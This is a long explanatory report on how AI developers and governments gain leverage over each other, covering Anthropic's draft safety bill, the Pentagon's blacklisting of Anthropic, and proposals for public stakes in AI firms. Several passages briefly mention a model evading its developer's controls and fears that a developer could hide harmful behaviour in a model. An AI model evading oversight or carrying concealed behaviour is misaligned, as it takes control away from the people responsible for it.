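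The draft would let the government block a model, but the test for doing so is demanding. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

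A draft bill tied to Anthropic would let a federal judge, rather than an agency, halt an AI model for 45 days, according to BagheeraAltered (2026) in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft also uses two thresholds, $500 million in revenue and $10^{25}$ for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model.

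Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and Democrats in Congress are divided over this.

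The objections came mainly from people who want strong AI safety laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and passing it could delay stronger regulation. The critics included Bores, whom Public First had spent about $15 million trying to elect.

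The word "imminent" makes the draft's standard hard to meet. Before a release, nobody has used the model to attack anything, so the government would have to convince a judge from tests alone that disaster was close. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department needed only a letter to take Fable offline. The public evidence about Fable would probably have fallen well short of the draft's standard.

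That doesn't make the test unreasonable. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But a law could require a judge's approval and still set a lower bar for danger. Anthropic's draft combined judicial approval, a good safeguard against arbitrary officials, with a danger threshold that would also protect Anthropic from officials with a fairly good case.

Another suspicion is that leading developers want regulation because it burdens their competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, made this argument about Anthropic to the New York Post in September. The draft gives the argument limited support, because a $500 million revenue test would presumably spare most small rivals, though it might affect a fast-growing mid-sized company.

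Anthropic first defended its proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Cimino added that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to turn into legislative language. After the backlash, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

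Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was offering to fix details while missing the main problem. A circulated bill shows what its backers will ask for, and the first text often becomes the starting point for negotiation. If the company best known for worrying about AI risk asks for a weak law, legislators will find it harder to demand more of other companies. A draft could plausibly matter in this way even if Congress never votes on it.

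Anthropic's draft has not changed any law so far. The company's expertise got the text into congressional offices, which is more than most interest groups manage. But once the text was public, outside experts could explain what was wrong with its clauses, and the company had to make concessions within days. Supplying draft text probably works best when few people know about it.

### Could an American developer leave?

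Companies can also influence rules by threatening to take their business elsewhere, though the threat is useful only if they can actually leave. When governments adjust to the possibility without anyone making a threat, political scientists call it structural power.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the large American developers can't. A company that wanted to escape American control would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights, and the president could block most of this without asking Congress:

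- Chips: the law on export controls treats moving controlled chips abroad as an export, even if the company keeps ownership of them.
- Money: under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, after finding an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.
- Weights: Redwood thinks the same emergency powers would cover intellectual property, including the trained model itself.

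Executives who defied these orders could go to prison. They also could not move abroad secretly, because a frontier developer would need millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan.

The company could instead abandon its American property and start again. Its leaders and researchers could probably leave as individuals, taking their own money and what they remember. They would then have to buy new chips, but Washington could press manufacturers not to sell to them by threatening the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. They also couldn't use any bank that does business in the United States. By the time the company had rebuilt, its competitors would be far ahead.

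The argument about chips is even stronger than Redwood makes it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. They don't own millions of chips that they could ship abroad, and they rent mainly from American companies, which the government can also give orders to.

The argument about model weights is weaker, because the Biden-era rule on exporting them is gone and a court might count them as "informational materials", which the emergency powers law exempts. A file is also much easier to move than a data centre. Still, a company that moved its weights abroad would need many chips to serve customers, so the chip controls would still largely constrain it even if the other controls failed.

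Redwood also has to predict that a president would use these powers, which seems likely. The government treats AI leadership as a matter of national security, and in June it took a leading model offline within hours of deciding that the model was a problem. Redwood expects the government to block a move to a friendly country too, and notes that the United States has pressured allies over chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran.

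### Gradual moves and smaller governments

A developer can make officials worry about losing its business without leaving the country. It could keep its head office in San Francisco but build its next data centre in Canada or Saudi Arabia and hire more of its new researchers in London. Each step would look like ordinary expansion, so US officials would find it awkward to treat any one of them as an attempt to leave.

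Redwood Research expects that a gradual departure would still provoke the government, and notes that the company would remain tied to American banks and cloud providers. This is a convincing argument that leaving wouldn't free a company from American law, but a less convincing one that threatening to leave wouldn't help it bargain. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but that rule is gone. A company can therefore credibly threaten to build its next site abroad, which would deprive the country of jobs and tax revenue. Officials who rely on AI investment for economic growth might make concessions to prevent that.

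An American state has less power over AI companies than the federal government does. It can't impose export controls or freeze a company's assets under the emergency powers law, and the Constitution limits its power to obstruct trade with other states. If a developer wanted to move from California to Texas, California could do little to stop it.

However, moving would not free the developer from California's rules, because a state can regulate out-of-state companies that serve its residents. The state would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the company would still have to comply or stop serving a very large market. This may be why Leading the Future's donors paid for a campaign to override state laws, which they would have had less reason to do if companies could escape those laws by moving.

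The threat to invest elsewhere also depends on people wanting the investment. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms, according to Stan. A governor whose voters oppose a data centre might welcome a company's plan to build it in another state.

Small countries have fewer protections than California. If one of them passed a rule that a developer disliked, the developer could stop serving the country and lose little of its revenue, while businesses and schools there would have to find another supplier. This threat is believable, and it works even if the developer has no office or data centre there to move. How much a withdrawal would hurt the country depends mostly on whether a rival developer is willing to follow the rule and take over the customers.

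## Who gains leverage when governments buy AI?

When a government and an AI company disagree about the terms of a sale, each side may stand to lose much more than the value of the contract. In the biggest dispute so far, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on a contract worth at most $200 million, then told a court that the government's reaction could cost the company billions.

### What each side gets from a sale

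Governments pay AI companies and also vouch for them. Much of the public information about this comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's decision in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude also received the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified government work. Such approvals may reassure a bank that is choosing a model.

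Selling to the military also helps a developer sell to the military's other suppliers. Defence contractors build AI models into the products they sell to the Pentagon, so they want models that the Pentagon accepts. A developer that loses the Pentagon's approval may lose these customers too, which gives the government more leverage than its own spending alone would.

The seller can limit how a government uses its model by training the model to refuse certain requests or by writing the limits into a contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The limits on using it for surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't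 alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

The seller gains leverage as the customer builds its work around the product. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, complained in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He added that getting a model into classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

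### Chatbots for a dollar

Developers have used very low prices to get into government offices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's civilian buying, announced deals that gave agencies ChatGPT or Claude for $1. Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents. The companies presumably hoped officials would get used to the products and later pay a normal price.

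Cancelling a $1 deal is a weak threat unless the company was counting on future revenue. The seller benefits only if the product becomes hard to remove, and chatbots turned out to be easy to remove. Officials who lost one could open another the next morning. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on Friday 27 February 2026, the GSA immediately suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week.

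At the Pentagon, by contrast, Claude was part of classified systems, and the department was still moving the last of that work to other suppliers in September. How deeply Claude was integrated seems to have mattered much more than how many agencies had signed up.

### What "any lawful use" means

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid any use the law allows. The department is also the first to judge what the law allows, often in classified work the supplier never sees.

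The clause matters only where the law permits something the supplier would like to forbid. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers. A model could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles, far more than an analyst could look through, and the rules on buying data do not account for this.

The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for similar terms since autumn 2025, when the two began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. Anthropic's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

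Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. The company also objected on principle, and said that giving up these limits would defeat its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

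The Pentagon's main argument concerned who should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's other lawsuit. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it says a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to the public for a war.

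Michael also had practical complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could phone the company to request an exception to one of the two limits. An officer would not want to wait for that call during an operation. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it.

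Anthropic's power over how the Pentagon used Claude was weaker than a "veto". It could not detect or prevent a breach of its terms, and its only remedy for one would have been to sue afterwards. But it could have declined to supply the next model, which is a serious threat when models go out of date within months and the customer has only one supplier. That gave the Pentagon a good reason to find more suppliers or stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a threat to national security.

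### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. The two threats make more sense together as bargaining, since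 the Pentagon wanted Claude badly and was trying to make it hard for Anthropic to refuse.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted his order to every federal agency. Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to issue the designation. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately.

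The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during that time. So the government was telling thousands of companies to drop a supplier it still needed.

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

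Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed in court that it had no way to do this, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. At a July hearing, government lawyers said that models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

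That worry is reasonable, because a customer can test a model extensively and still miss something. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Its specific argument against Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters that relied on different laws, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, which have had opposite results.

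| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage or subversion of national security systems by an "adversary" | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court for the Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| What Anthropic challenged | This designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The other designation |
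| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked all three measures | 8 April: the court refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest position | A permanent order blocks the measures | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November |

The March injunction led the administration to remove the risk labels covered by that case and clear the way for officials and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

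In August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had broken the law on designations. She relied partly on timing, because Hegseth had announced the conclusion on a Friday and Michael wrote the reasons the following Monday. She also asked why officials who thought Anthropic might sabotage its software would continue to negotiate a contract with it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found for several of the agencies it had sued.

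Her final order makes the block permanent but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). When she ruled, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold because both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against the August judgment too.

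The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In an April passage that MeriTalk quotes, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. In September, Judges Katsas and Rao held, over Judge Henderson's dissent, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). They thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

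The courts differed partly because they were judging different measures. Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is fairly close to a customer's ordinary choice of supplier, while forbidding every military contractor to buy Claude for any purpose goes far beyond that. The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin thought the stated security concern was a pretext, but the majority in Washington accepted it.

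In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, writes that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

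For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it can't enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### A small contract and a loss of billions

The Pentagon's contract was worth very little to Anthropic compared with its other business. In July 2025 the department agreed to pay it up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was reportedly about $14 billion in February 2026. Dividing $200 million by $14 billion gives 1.4%, but that compares two years of payments with one year of revenue. The correct comparison is:

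$$\frac{\$100\text{ million a year}}{\$14\text{ billion a year}} \approx 0.7\%$$

Even this is a maximum, because the Pentagon may have spent less than the limit. The share also shrank quickly as Anthropic grew. Six months of payments at the full rate would have been about 0.3% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the contract could bring in per year on average. The company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon.

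An Anthropic executive supplied these estimates for a lawsuit in which large losses would help the company's case, so they may be high. The government offered no evidence against them and argued instead that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures after only four weeks.

She was right that the growth is weak evidence about the measures she had blocked. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic could evidently withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer. Nobody knows whether it could have withstood a lasting ban on dealing with every company that sells to the military.

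### How the pressure spread

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and rent Anthropic the data centres its models run on. If they had followed Hegseth's post literally, they would have had to stop renting to Anthropic. Lin found that nothing in the law on designations authorised such a boycott, but companies had to decide how to respond before any judge ruled.

Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in the four weeks before the injunction to express fear or confusion, and investors had similar questions. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that the measures had led companies to end contracts and freeze partnerships.

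Suppose a software firm earns $50 million a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $1 million. Its engineers use Claude for both military and civilian products, and they often reuse code from one in the other. To comply with even a narrow ban, the firm would have to separate the two and prove it had. Buying a rival model for everyone would be cheaper and safer. The firm would therefore have good reason to do more than the law requires, even though it might like Claude and disagree with the government.

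The September ruling covers only Pentagon work, but lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Anthropic warned investors about this kind of reaction in its prospectus.

The government's leverage over Anthropic therefore came mostly from other companies' dependence on the government. Anthropic could choose to give up $100 million a year, but it had no control over how much risk its customers would take on its behalf.

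### Who replaced Claude?

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department was slightly late, since the 180 days had run out at the start of September.

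Military users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, were by then working with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk despite Lin's judgment, because the D.C. Circuit had not paused the other designation.

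Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to call the change a success. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less enthusiastic about the military's AI tools. The official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions rather than the models that replaced Claude, because users could not build AI agents or connect a model to their email.

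Hegseth's January instruction requires "any lawful use" terms from every AI supplier, so the replacements presumably accepted them. OpenAI may have got something in return. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on and dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor and wrote this on the day Anthropic lost the customer. But a developer could plausibly accept the Pentagon's wording and use technical safeguards to prevent some of the uses it allows.

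Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If their employers had also refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth would have had few other suppliers to turn to. Once OpenAI signed, the Pentagon could wait for Anthropic to concede.

The Pentagon came out of the dispute less dependent on any single developer. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it, and promised that the department would "never again" do so. Moving the work took more than half a year, but the next time a supplier refuses its terms, the department will already have other models running on its classified systems.

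Anthropic recovered some of its leverage by making Mythos. The Pentagon could replace Claude as a general tool, but Mythos had no obvious substitute at the time for finding security flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it within weeks of its announcement in April. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May, government lawyers were defending the designation in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos. This leverage did not protect the company from the export directive in June.

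The dispute has also worried companies that had no part in it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply-chain risk. A person in the contracting industry told Washington Technology's sister publication in April that companies feared losing work over their past public positions, even if they had done the job well. Anthropic could afford to refuse and then spend months in court because private customers provided nearly all of its revenue, but a company that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would probably have signed.

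## What influence comes with money and ownership?

A government that can't get what it wants from an AI company as a customer might try to get it as an owner. In the summer of 2026, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all backed the idea of giving the American public a stake in the leading developers. But a shareholder may have no say in what a company does, and a government that makes money from a company may become more reluctant to restrain it.

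### Profits, votes and vetoes

Ordinary shares usually combine a claim on profits with votes on who runs the company, but a company can separate these rights and give them to different people. It can also give someone a veto over particular decisions. Control rights are votes, vetoes and the power to appoint directors.

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is mainly a claim on profits. In August 2025 the government converted CHIPS Act grants into 9.9% of the company at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Intel said when it announced the deal that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. The stake cost $8.9 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). By early July 2026 Intel's shares had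 risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, so the stake was worth more than $40 billion on paper. Chip shares had risen generally, and the government didn't need influence over Intel to make this gain.

The US government's "golden share" in US Steel lets officials veto plant closures and certain other business decisions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The company gave the government this share to win approval for a merger with Nippon Steel of Japan. As a shareholder in Intel, by contrast, the government could only try to persuade the board or the other shareholders to keep a factory open.

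The government got both sets of rights by using leverage it already had, since Intel wanted the grants and US Steel needed the approval. The administration has made many similar deals. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration has stakes in roughly 20 private companies. In the spring of 2026, the administration agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

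A golden share in an AI developer could let officials veto the sale of the company, a new data centre abroad or a decision to stop serving the military. It was unclear in July whether the White House wanted one, and the public discussion was mostly about sharing the profits.

### The proposals of 2026

Altman first pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round.

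Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage of its shares. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part.

A fund containing only OpenAI's 5% would make very little difference to most people. The stake's $42.6 billion value comes to about $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

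Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was considering public stakes in AI companies, and told reporters that such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing". He said he would probably meet the big developers the following week. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such stakes existed at that point. The CHIPS Act had provided the money and authority for the Intel deal, but a fund of shares from AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress.

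Anthropic seems to have stayed out of these talks, at least until early July. A single anonymous source told Reuters then that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In a recent paper, though, Anthropic had supported sharing wealth through accounts that would give everyone some capital, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt.

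Sanders wants far more than 5%. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public fund would then have votes and seats on the companies' boards. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. Fast-growing AI companies generally spend their money on expansion instead of dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, which would gradually reduce its votes.

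None of these proposals has become law or led to an announced deal. A person familiar with the OpenAI talks told Axios in July that they were very preliminary, and there has been little public sign of progress since. Sanders's bill will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it. He could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could still veto it. Trump said in June that he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on the economics, though that doesn't mean he would agree to take half of every company.

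### Was the offer a trade?

The report about the 5% stake came out six days after OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The timing might suggest that OpenAI was offering shares in return for permission. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval, and he was also one of the officials with whom Altman had raised the idea of the stake.

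However, Altman had been suggesting a stake for more than a year, so the idea can't have come from the delay to GPT-5.6. The Financial Times published its story on 2 July, but OpenAI may have named the figure of 5% long before then. OpenAI may still have pushed the idea harder because it was in trouble, but the dates can't show whether it did.

The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July without any public agreement on shares. This is weak evidence against a direct swap of approval for shares, though the two sides could have reached a private understanding. A message or draft agreement that made the launch conditional on the shares would be better evidence of whether there was a swap. Even without a bargain, OpenAI was discussing a gift worth $42.6 billion with some of the people deciding when it could sell its best product, and both sides would have known that.

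### What would 5% of Anthropic buy?

Anthropic has separated profits from control more thoroughly than most companies. The groups with different rights in its registration statement correspond to five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | No votes, except where the law requires them |
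| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Votes on a few matters |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |

Suppose the US government held 5% of the Class A shares. Its share of the general votes would be:

$$5\% \times 49.9\% \approx 2.5\%$$

At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, this stake could be worth up to $75 billion. Yet the founders could outvote the government even if every other shareholder voted with it. The government couldn't choose any directors, because the trust elects the majority and the founders have enough votes to decide the rest. A Gulf state fund with the same shares would have the same problem. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

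According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about 1.7 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they do, they will hold about 2% of the company's value but still control 50.1% of the general votes.

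The founders' 50.1% is a share of general shareholder votes, while the trust's power is over board seats, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The founders' share therefore can't be added to the trust's majority on the board. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

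A 5% holder could gain influence if the founders disagreed. When most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The government's 5% of Class A would then effectively count as 5% of the total. The same would happen if the founders' share disappeared, which it does once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. In both cases, the trust would still elect most directors.

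The same structure would limit Sanders's plan, because half of the Class A shares would bring just under 25% of the general votes. To give the public real control of Anthropic, the law would also have to override the founders' share and the trust.

In October Anthropic put 5% of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund and gave none to the government. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. It also says the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value.

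Anthropic owns the fund outright, and the government has no announced role in it, whereas OpenAI's proposal would give the government an asset. Anthropic's fund may be generous, but the public can't enforce that generosity. For now, Anthropic's board will decide where the money goes, according to passages of the filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

An ordinary 5% stake in an AI company probably wouldn't do much to help the White House regulate the company's research and releases, though SiliconANGLE suggested that a government stake might allow more active regulation. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable without owning any of the company, and 2.5% of the votes would not have made this easier. A golden share could give the government more influence, because it could cover business decisions that export law doesn't reach.

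### How governments come to rely on AI spending

A government that owns no shares in AI companies may still need the AI industry to do well. The industry's spending can raise economic growth, share prices and tax revenue, all of which help whoever is in office.

The data-centre boom has added less to US growth than its size suggests. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money in the boom goes on imports, which don't add to GDP because GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company spends $1 billion on chips made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but the same amount is subtracted as imports.

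Furman's estimate doubles, to about 0.6%, when it includes the stock market boom that came with the construction. When share prices rise, people with shares or pensions feel richer and spend more. The opposite happens when prices fall. Quartz reported that AI-linked stocks lost more than a trillion dollars in value in the same week as the news about public stakes. Many voters would notice a long fall, because AI firms make up so much of the American stock market.

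An AI developer that makes a loss pays little or no tax on profits, but data centres can bring in local property tax, employees pay income tax, and early investors pay tax when they sell their shares at a gain. Tax revenue in a state like California, which taxes capital gains as ordinary income, may therefore depend more on AI companies' share prices than on their profits.

The companies have also promised to spend enormous amounts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Adding the $389.9 billion it has promised cloud providers gives about $807 billion, close to Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion. Nolan reported that a filing in early November put all of Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion. At its third-quarter rate,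 the company would take about 13 years to bring in that much revenue.

Anthropic expects to grow, and it doesn't have to pay all the money it has promised at once. But cloud companies, builders and electricity suppliers are making plans around that money, and some will have borrowed to do so. If a developer broke its promises, the losses would spread to companies that many people don't think of as AI companies.

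### Would Washington rescue a developer?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned that AI companies could take on too much debt and risk, then ask taxpayers to save them so that the economy doesn't crash. In November 2025 she asked the White House to promise not to bail out OpenAI or its competitors. Quartz explains that a public stake in OpenAI would make this concern more serious, because letting the company fail would wipe out the public's shares. Deciding whether to rescue OpenAI would be particularly awkward for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He heads the council that is supposed to prevent financial crises, and is also one of the officials with whom Altman reportedly discussed the stake.

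Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government to own a stake in them partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which has so far kept its public benefit shares. A 5% stake would be fairly cheap insurance if it made a rescue much more likely.

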